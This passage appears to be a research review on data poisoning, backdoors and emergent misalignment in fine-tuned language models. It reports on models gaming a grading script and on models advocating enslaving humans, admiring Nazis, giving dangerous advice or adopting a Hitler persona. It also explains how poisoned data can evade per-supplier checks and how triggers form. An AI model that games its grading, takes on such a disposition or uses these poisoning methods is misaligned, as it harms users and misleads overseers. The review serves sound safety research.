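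The same effect appeared in another model and with a behaviour other than German answers. In Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, the share of German answers rose from 0% to 98.7% as clean lists were added to 15,000 poisoned ones. In another version of the experiment, the teacher loved owls. Training on 10,000 poisoned lists alone made the student name the owl as its favourite animal only 0.4 percentage points more often for Michael than for other names. Adding 100,000 clean lists widened the gap to 49.8 points.

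One student learned five backdoors at once, each linking a name to a language: Wilhelm to German, Pierre to French, Carlos to Spanish, Dmitri to Russian and Juma to Swahili, though the Swahili output was mostly repetitive text. When the triggers were common American names instead, training produced only the German and French backdoors. A name's existing association with a language apparently makes the backdoor easier to learn.

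### Birds, cheating and handwritten digits

The effect of clean data might have been specific to subliminal learning, so Clarke and colleagues looked for it in three settings where no teacher was passing on a hidden trait.

One experiment used the 208 old bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* mentioned earlier. Each poisoned request began with the name Michael. The clean examples used current bird names from the same book, with requests from James or Alice. The trait was a nineteenth-century persona, which could show up in answers about military technology or the role of women. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate was 71.9%, while the rate for the other names stayed at or below 6.1%. The lenient judge inflates these rates, but it is unlikely to have produced a gap this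 large. The extra training steps did not produce it either, since Gemma reached only 7.7% when trained for just as long on a set of the same size with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600.

A second setting involved reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a test is graded to score well. In one training example, the user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and says that the score depends on the proportion of technical terms. The answer is little more than a string of such terms. The researchers put an inoculation prompt before each poisoned example. This is an explicit instruction to behave badly, meant to keep the model from doing so when the instruction is absent. In this setting, the instruction was that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own honest answers to other tasks from the same dataset, with a standard prompt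 about being a helpful assistant.

The researchers then asked unrelated questions and counted harmful or hostile answers. Under the inoculation prompt, the rate was 6.7% for students trained only on poisoned examples and 15.7% for students trained on 20% poisoned data. One student in the 20% group advised a user to wait and see after a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery. Under the standard prompt, the 20% group's rate was 4.5%, about the same as before fine-tuning. It rose to 9.5% under a new prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention grading, so the exact prompt wasn't needed to trigger the behavior. The effect of mixing in clean data was much smaller here than in the other settings, but training length can't have caused it, because every run used 970 examples and the same number of steps.

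The third setting, an image classifier, gives the clearest view of what might be going on. Clarke and colleagues took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white square in one corner of each, and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the square. After training, the network classified only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when the researchers added the square. When the training set also included 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, that figure rose to 60.5%. It rose even though the network saw each poisoned image only about 8 times in the larger set, compared with about 38 times in the smaller one, because training always lasted 1,500 steps.

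The results for the digits 0 to 4 suggest why. When trained without the clean images, the network classified 83.5% of these digits as 7 even when they had no square. It had mostly learned to label 0 to 4 as 7, a rule that fits the poisoned images but doesn't apply to a 5 or a 9. The clean images contradicted this rule, which left the square as the only feature that predicted the wrong label. A rule about the square also applies to digits that the researchers never poisoned.

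### What the clean data has to contain

If this account is right, clean data should help only when it contradicts the wrong rule. It has to involve the same task and format as the poison, without the trigger or the trait, which is what "contrastive clean data" means. Clarke and colleagues tested this by changing the clean part of the reward-hacking training set while keeping the poisoned 20%:

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
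|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions (CodeAlpaca) | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions (Open-Platypus) | 7.6% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 6.0% |
| None | 6.7% |

The closest match had the largest effect. The lower values are too similar to rank with much confidence. General instructions do seem to have provided some contrast, perhaps because they include short writing tasks like those in the poisoned data.

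In the other settings, unrelated data did not strengthen the backdoor. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German rate was 0%. Replacing half of the lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. In the image experiment, adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate to 6.2%. The bird experiment also tested clean answers that gave modern names for the same birds as in the poisoned examples. With 4% poison and a corrected list of names, these answers produced a persona rate of 77.5% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 39.8% for names of other birds from Audubon's book. General instructions produced almost no persona.

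Who wrote the clean data can also matter. In one experiment, the teacher was a model trained to be misaligned only when talking to Michael. Students reached a peak misalignment rate of 74.6% when the same teacher also wrote the clean lists for other users, but 33.6% when the original model wrote them. Lists from two different models probably differ in many small ways, and a student could pick up on any of them instead of the name. The clean data doesn't have to match the poisoned data perfectly, though. Even random integers in the right format worked as clean answers for Gemma, which reached German rates of 38% to 46%, about half its rate with the original model's lists. For Qwen3-8B, they had no consistent effect.

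### How much poison, and which optimizer

Adding clean data doesn't make up for having too few poisoned examples. Models trained on 100,000 clean lists and 400 poisoned ones produced no German. With the same amount of clean data, the peak rate of German output averaged 21.3% with 500 poisoned lists, 40.7% with 650 and 78.0% with 1,500.

This minimum also depends on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, every run with batches of 16, 32 or 64 stayed at 0%, while runs with batches of 256 peaked at 24%, 2% and 24%. The backdoor began to appear when the average batch contained about one poisoned example. This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' suggestion that the number of steps on poisoned data matters, since smaller batches spread the poison over more steps. However, the learning rate was the same at every batch size, so the comparison isn't a clean test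 of their idea.

Gemma also learned the backdoor without clean data when given enough poison. Trained on poisoned lists alone, it reached an average peak of 26% with 50,000 lists, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000. So clean data was necessary for Gemma only when there were between a few thousand and about 50,000 poisoned lists. For Qwen3-8B, the range was from about 500 to more than 100,000.

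The optimizer mattered more than the size of the LoRA. Gemma learned the German backdoor with a LoRA of any rank from 1 to 64 when trained with AdamW, which scales the update for each weight separately. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to every weight, Gemma never answered in German. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues had already found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that subliminal learning fails under plain SGD. They traced the failure to very large gradients in a small fraction of the LoRA's weights, which drown out the faint signal that carries the trait.

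In the bird experiment, which involved no subliminal signal, SGD transmitted the persona slightly, but not just to Michael. The persona appeared in 8.8% of answers to him and 10.1% of answers to others. SGD may have trouble with weak features such as a single name. Clarke and colleagues also acknowledge they can't rule out that the SGD runs simply needed more training.

### A regression model of the effect

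The poisoned lists always combine two features, the task of continuing a list of numbers and the name Michael. The student could link the shift towards German to either one. Clarke and colleagues model the choice with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. The penalty represents fine-tuning's tendency to stay close to the original model.

Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, and let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts of it that the student attributes to the task and to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, which doesn't change the average result, the student minimises

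$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constant $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same prompts without the trigger). The constants $a$ and $c$ are the penalties for linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Both are measured in examples, so a penalty of $a = 50$ works like 50 extra examples of the task without the trait. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The part with $q\,n_c$ is the error on the clean ones, where any trait linked to the task counts as a mistake.

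Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The network represents the task strongly because the task shapes the whole prompt and answer, while the trigger is only one word. A strong feature needs a smaller change in weight than a weak one to have the same effect.

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$n_p\,r = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

where $r = \theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}$ is the part of the trait that the student fails to learn. Since $r$, $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ add up to $\theta$, we can write the first two in terms of $b_{\text{trig}}$ and divide. The share of the trait attributed to the trigger, $L = b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$, is then

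$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The test questions may contain Michael's name but never a list of numbers, so $L$ is the only part of the trait that can show up in the answers.

To illustrate the formula, Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, $c/n_p$ is 0.3 and $c/a$ is 30, so $L = 1/31.3$, or about 0.03. Nearly all of the trait goes to the task. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples ($q = 1$) shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and $L$ rises to about 0.76. The table compares these and other values with the German rates of Qwen3-8B at the end of training:

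| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | $L$ | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 | 18.0% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 0.50 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 72.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 0.81 | 58.7% |

The numbers in the last two columns needn't be equal, because $L$ is a share of the trait's strength, the formula's constants are illustrative, not measured, and the German rate is assumed only to rise with $L$. But both columns should rank the rows in the same order, and they don't for the last two rows. This probably isn't chance, because repeat runs gave 76.7% for the larger training set and 36.7% for the smaller. The reason may be training length, which the formula doesn't include. Training ran for 8,210 steps on the larger set and about 2,350 on the smaller.

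The formula also puts the peak in the wrong place. For a training set of fixed size, $L$ is highest when the poisoned share is $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$. This is 50% for perfectly matched clean data, but the observed peak was at 30% or 35%. Lowering $q$ to about 0.18 would move the peak to 30% and put the last two rows in the right order, at 0.72 and 0.64. But the clean and poisoned prompts came from the same templates, so there is little reason to expect such a low $q$, and a formula with three adjustable constants can easily fit a handful of results.

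Some results don't fit the formula for any choice of constants. Without clean data, $L$ can never exceed $a/(a+c)$, about 0.03 here, yet Gemma learned the backdoor from poison alone. So did Qwen3-8B when the researchers added Michael's name to the prompts only after the teacher had written its lists. Training on 30,000 of these lists gave German rates of 28% to 70%. Under the formula, more examples of both kinds should always raise $L$, but in the experiment with the misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave 26%. The formula also leaves out batches and the optimizer. Clarke and colleagues call it a simplified hypothesis, which seems fair.

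They also looked for signs of it inside two students by measuring how far fine-tuning had shifted each one's internal activations in the direction that an instruction to speak German shifts them. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units on prompts with Michael's name and 51 on prompts with other names, although the student never answered in German. In a student trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the shift was 600 for Michael, compared with 736 for the instruction itself, and almost zero for other names. Clean data had thus made a weak, general lean towards German stronger and specific to Michael. The regression model predicts roughly this, although the first student's shift was already somewhat larger for Michael.

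### Why the near-constant count still holds

Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly matters, which seems to contradict all this. But their fine-tuning sets always held one refusal for every poisoned example, and those refusals were contrastive clean data. They enlarged the datasets only with ordinary instructions, which have little to do with harmful questions.

In the regression model this corresponds to $n_p$ matched clean examples and a large number with $q$ near 0. The unrelated ones drop out, leaving

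$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_p)}$$

which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on the size of the dataset. The agreement is only suggestive, because Souly and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of harmful question that they trained them on. Without the refusals, Llama might simply have learned to comply with every harmful question, and they didn't run that test. Their pretraining experiments had contrast built in as well, since each poisoned document began with ordinary text, and so did the billions of other tokens without a trigger.

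A trait with no trigger differs from a backdoor because ordinary clean data contradicts it directly. The attack in *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* aimed to shift behaviour broadly, and its success depended on the share of poisoned data. In an earlier experiment that Clarke and colleagues cite, drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped subliminal learning. So it helps to ask which of the rules a model could learn are contradicted by the clean data before asking how much clean data there is.

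### Checking a dataset in parts

Suppose a company buys training data from two suppliers and tests each delivery by fine-tuning a small model on it. The first delivery is the 5,000 lists for Michael, and the second is the 100,000 clean lists. Neither test model ever answers in German, so the company approves both deliveries, combines them, and gets a model with a backdoor. Someone reading the files would have seen that every request in the first delivery came from Michael, but would have found nothing linking the name to German, because all the answers are lists of numbers. Testing a model trained on the combined data would have revealed the backdoor only if the company had tried the name Michael.

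This could happen without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. For example, if the model that supplies the legal answers has an unwanted trait, legal questions could become the trigger, and the other models' normal answers would provide the contrast. Clarke and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. Their reward-hacking experiment is closer to current practice, since developers already use inoculation prompts. A developer who tested the inoculated examples separately would have seen a misalignment rate of 6.7%, barely above the baseline, and might have concluded they were safe to mix in.

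Removing suspicious examples may not be enough either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up in fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples left these behaviours in place, but keeping the prompts and replacing the answers with another model's removed them. Engels and Nanda attribute the behaviours largely to traits passed on by the model that wrote the original answers. Learning from contrast could also explain why replacement worked when deletion didn't, since only replacement gives the model examples that contradict the unwanted behaviour.

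Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising any feature that reveals where an example came from, such as a template or a tag, before combining data from different sources. They haven't tested this as a defence, but it has some support from the runs where taking out the names removed the German backdoor completely.

It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) say they showed it "in small models fine-tuned on datasets we constructed". The two language models have 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the runs used LoRA. Nobody has looked for the effect in pretraining or in the full fine-tuning of a large model.

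The effect also occurs only when the poison is weak on its own. When the researchers used 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, the student became misaligned without any clean data. When they added an inoculation prompt to the poisoned examples, 200 were enough to produce a misalignment rate of at least 44% under that prompt. Clean data then mostly removed the misalignment on prompts without the trigger, which is the more familiar result.

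A larger model showed a hint of something similar. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked it general questions in a format that resembled the code. On some questions, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and became rarer as the share increased further. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, based on six runs at each of three key mixtures. Averaged over all the questions, however, the rate of misaligned answers rose steadily, from 22.3% when one fifth of the data was insecure code to 25.0% when nine tenths was.

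## When does a narrow bad habit become a broad disposition?

In the bird-name experiment, a model trained on outdated names picked up a nineteenth-century outlook on unrelated subjects. In emergent misalignment, the harmful version of this effect, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect reported in *Emergent Misalignment* by accident. They were studying whether models can describe their own learned habits, and had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When they asked this model whether it was aligned with human values, its answer was no.

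The training data paired 6,000 requests for simple Python code with answers that each contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) describes the user in these examples as a novice who might run the code. The researchers then asked the model about things other than programming, such as its thoughts on humans and AI. In some answers, the model said that AIs should enslave humans. In others, it expressed admiration for the Nazis or gave dangerous advice without a warning.

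A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. A misalignment rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

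Three control datasets helped isolate the cause. The first had secure code in the answers. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. The third, taken from Bowen and colleagues, trained the model to comply with harmful requests. None produced more than trivial misalignment on the eight questions.

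The teaching control is the most informative because its answers are the same as those in the insecure dataset, so the code alone can't explain the result. The two datasets differ in what the code suggests about the assistant that wrote it, since hiding a flaw from a novice is malicious, unlike supplying one to a teacher. The third control rules out the explanation that training had only worn away the model's refusals, because the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

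### What researchers have found since

Insecure code is a fairly weak cause of broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every dataset caused more misalignment than the code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than blatantly wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Rewarding bad advice made models broadly misaligned, even though a score carries far less information than a written answer.

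The training data doesn't have to be harmful. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on odd artistic tastes and on toilet humour. Of the coherent answers to the eight questions, 5.9% were misaligned after training on odd tastes and 4.5% after training on toilet humour, similar to some published rates for malicious code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report in *Inoculation Prompting* that popular tastes don't have this effect. Their examples of unpopular tastes include a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

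How much a model changes depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, using the same method each time. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and telling users what they want to hear, and left out any test prompt on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they compared the rate before fine-tuning, $r$, with the rate after, $r'$:

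$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

If a model deceived in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 80% after, it moved half of the way to 100%, so $\Delta = 0.5$. The average $\Delta$ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may be ordinary mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and LoRA left part of it untouched, which may partly explain its low score. Each combination also had only one training run. But models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, which extends the secure-code control to a dozen datasets.

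### Remedies that leave a trigger behind

Developers can try to reduce misalignment by mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, or changing the prompts so that the bad behaviour looks like something the user wanted. In April 2026 Dubiński and colleagues reported tests of all three. Each removed most or all of the misalignment on ordinary questions, but some of it came back when the prompt resembled the training data, which they call conditional misalignment.

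In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave some to maritime versions of them. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When a user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

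With 100 answers per question, 8.7% is only eight or nine, but the rates rose with the share of poisonous recipes, and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous, so the clean data didn't always confine the behaviour to its context.

The safe recipes act as contrastive clean data because they contradict the rule "poison people" and leave fish as the feature that predicts poison. The cue turned out to be broader than fish dishes, since a mention of a fishing trip was enough to trigger the behavior.

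In the mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers mentioned in the last section, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The table sets the 20% mixture beside other models trained on insecure code:

| Model and training data | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | Coding context | 20% | 65% |
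| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% chat | Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Python string | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Request for class materials | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in good data reduced misalignment well on ordinary questions but poorly on questions with the cue. Even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, the model still gave some misaligned answers when the cue was present. The pattern also appeared with other data and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model. After training on a mixture that included bad security advice, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers when the user asked for an explanation suited to a complete beginner.

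Training on good data afterwards worked much better. In separate runs, the researchers followed the insecure code with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. Misalignment fell as the number grew, both with and without the coding cue. After 10,000 conversations, the rate with the cue was 0.41%, or roughly ten misaligned answers in 2,400, compared with 22.3% in the mixed model. Two of the eight questions produced most of those misaligned answers. GPT-4o had a rate of zero before any fine-tuning, so the helpful conversations had not fully repaired the model.

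Wang and colleagues had already reported that just 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in their GPT-4o to 0.1% on ordinary questions, and that 120 good answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. They didn't test the repaired models with a coding cue. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests another reason for caution. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

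The last row of the table qualifies the result of the original teaching control. After training on code that users had requested for a class, GPT-4.1 looked normal on ordinary questions. It became misaligned when a question came with a note about preparing class materials, even though the note said the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test. The purpose stated in training still made a large difference to how the models answered ordinary questions, but in GPT-4.1 it had partly become a trigger.

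### Inoculation prompting

The teaching requests resemble the inoculation prompts in the reward-hacking experiment, which ask for bad behaviour only during training. Tan and colleagues demonstrated inoculation with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 later answered in English, though often still in capitals.

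This might work because the instruction lowers the loss on Spanish answers. Without it, a Spanish word in answer to an English question is improbable, so training has to raise its probability a lot. The instruction makes Spanish likely from the start, which leaves much less to correct. Tan and colleagues propose that the model is then under little pressure to change its behaviour in general.

One of their experiments supports this. They taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on the Spanish answers with the instruction "You are Bob." The instruction worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, but had no such effect on a model that hadn't learned about Bob. It seems to help by making the model expect the behaviour. A matching experiment, in which the model learned that Alice writes in capitals, gave a weaker result.

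The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, examples of cheating on a grading test, and unpopular artistic tastes. An instruction of similar form with no reference to flawed code didn't help. An instruction that the model was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token also weakened a backdoor, even though it didn't name the trigger. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation in a stage of training before fine-tuning. In one model, this cut broad misalignment after training on risky advice from 41% to 17%. On average, the method did about as well as inoculation prompting on questions outside the training subject, and worse on questions within it.

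However, the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, though it had no such effect on the original model or on a model trained on secure code.

In the most striking experiment, the researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless-looking questions about personal tastes and details. The answers to the 90 questions fit Adolf Hitler's biography and used a distinctive format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in this format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models rarely or never did so when given no instruction, but the rate was nearly 100% when they were given the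 training instruction again. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also elicited the persona, despite meaning the opposite.

With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. That instruction also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation, so it isn't a neutral test. When the training instruction instead asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person, the trigger was much narrower, and the persona returned only with that instruction or one very close to it in meaning.

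It is hard to say how much of the benefit of inoculation comes from reduced pressure to change. Riché and nielsrolf examined seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) and found that models often learn to tie a trait to patterns in the training prompt. Removing the inoculation instruction at test time then makes the model look better because a cue is missing, even if training changed the model as much as it would have without the instruction. Testing the model both with and without the instruction helps separate these explanations.

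Inoculation may leave a weaker trigger when the model writes its own training answers, which researchers call on-policy data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with an instruction to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the model trained on its own wrong answers, the same instruction later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. After on-policy training, instructions with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from on-policy data, but Qwen3-32B did not.

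Including the reasoning behind each answer also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training instruction was 18.4% after training on answers that another model had written without reasoning, and 3.1% when that model had reasoned first and the training data included its reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning text and kept only the final answers, the rate rose to only 6.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, such as the kind of answer a model writes after reasoning, or the empty reasoning tags left in the data.

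### Why does the lesson spread?

One explanation starts from the fact that language models learn to imitate many kinds of writer. Suppose a model is unsure whether the assistant it should imitate is helpful ($H$) or malicious ($M$). If it treated the training examples $d_1, \dots, d_n$ as independent evidence, the odds would be

$$\frac{P(M \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(H \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid M)}{P(d_i \mid H)}$$

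Suppose a malicious assistant would put a security flaw in 30% of its programs, and a helpful one would do so by mistake in 3%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by ten. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, and the odds would not change. This matches the difference between the insecure dataset and the teaching control. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, which only shows the direction in which the examples shift the model. In the original experiments, misalignment grew gradually, whereas in the calculation six flawed programs would be enough to turn million-to-one odds against malice into even odds.

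Some of the best evidence for the persona explanation comes from a base model, one that has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code and found far more misalignment when the data presented the code as an assistant's work. When the speakers were labelled "User" and "Assistant", 58.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when they were labelled "User_1" and "User_2". Fine-tuning on secure code gave 2.6% and 1.6%, respectively.

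As Evans points out, the persona explanation doesn't account for why the model changes everywhere, since it could fit the training data by being malicious only when it writes code. A second explanation is that special cases are harder to learn. "Be malicious" is one change, while "be malicious when writing code and otherwise stay the same" also requires the model to recognise the context. Every training example is bad, so nothing penalises the simpler rule. The regression model in the previous section relied on the same idea. Dubiński and colleagues cite Soligo and others (2026), who found that models learn the broad solution by default and represent it differently from the narrow one.

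This would also explain conditional misalignment. Ordinary conversations mixed into the training data make general malice costly, so the special case becomes worth learning.

Nadaf looked for a direction in which the loss of a 14-billion-parameter model was unusually flat and didn't find one. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along the persona directions as along random ones. This is evidence against the idea that the disposition moves easily because the loss hardly depends on it. The broad disposition is also more fragile than the narrow habit. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) diluted four misaligned models by merging each with an unrelated, harmless LoRA, and the broad misalignment faded before the bad advice they had learned directly. The narrow habit can therefore survive without the disposition, even if training tends to produce both.

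### Looking for a persona inside the model

A third group of explanations concerns the features inside a model that are responsible for the change. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each corresponding to a direction in that activity. They looked for features that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. They then tested these features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs.

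One feature that stood out responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also distinguished all their misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

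Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering the models with these features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material did. This fits the result with the speaker labels, since a story about a villain doesn't present the assistant as one.

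Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before the bad training. He had a model that had never seen the bad data read the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless, and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity gave a small set of persona directions, largely shared across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model produced a misalignment rate of up to 45.4%.

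This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that one can remove the disposition and keep the habit. It also used a single model, whose judged answers didn't reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the teaching version. Misalignment rates were 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the teaching version. Only a more sensitive measurement, of how the first training step would shift the probabilities of good and bad answers, separated the two in the expected order.

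The main objection to a single evil persona comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, models tended to give worse answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. The researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. Still, it was close to zero for the same models before fine-tuning.

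The format of the data also mattered. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. In one model, the misalignment directions from bad medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

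Costa and Vicente suggest in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that training on bad data may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. A model could then behave badly because its assistant character has changed for the worse, because it mixes its characters up, or both.

These explanations partly answer different questions. The persona account explains why training on hidden flaws would make a model malicious, the special-case account explains why the malice isn't confined to code, and distance from the training data explains where it shows most. They conflict mainly over whether all bad datasets strengthen the same malicious persona. The results of Li, Dai and their colleagues are evidence against a single shared persona, although several datasets in the same format could still share one. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open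 because each account rests on different models, data and training methods.

### What a test has to measure

In these experiments, a model trained on a narrow behaviour may also learn a broader disposition, which a test for the narrow behaviour can't detect. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the inoculation prompt, just as the ordinary insecure-code models did. Someone who tested only their code would have seen little reason to prefer either, though the ordinary models were broadly misaligned and the inoculated ones mostly weren't.

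Adding the usual eight questions is not always enough. In Domingues and colleagues' results for insecure code, averaged over their eight models, the misalignment rate on those questions was 0.00, but their measure of discrimination had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The eight questions were a fair guide to how much a model had changed overall, but not to which behaviours had changed.

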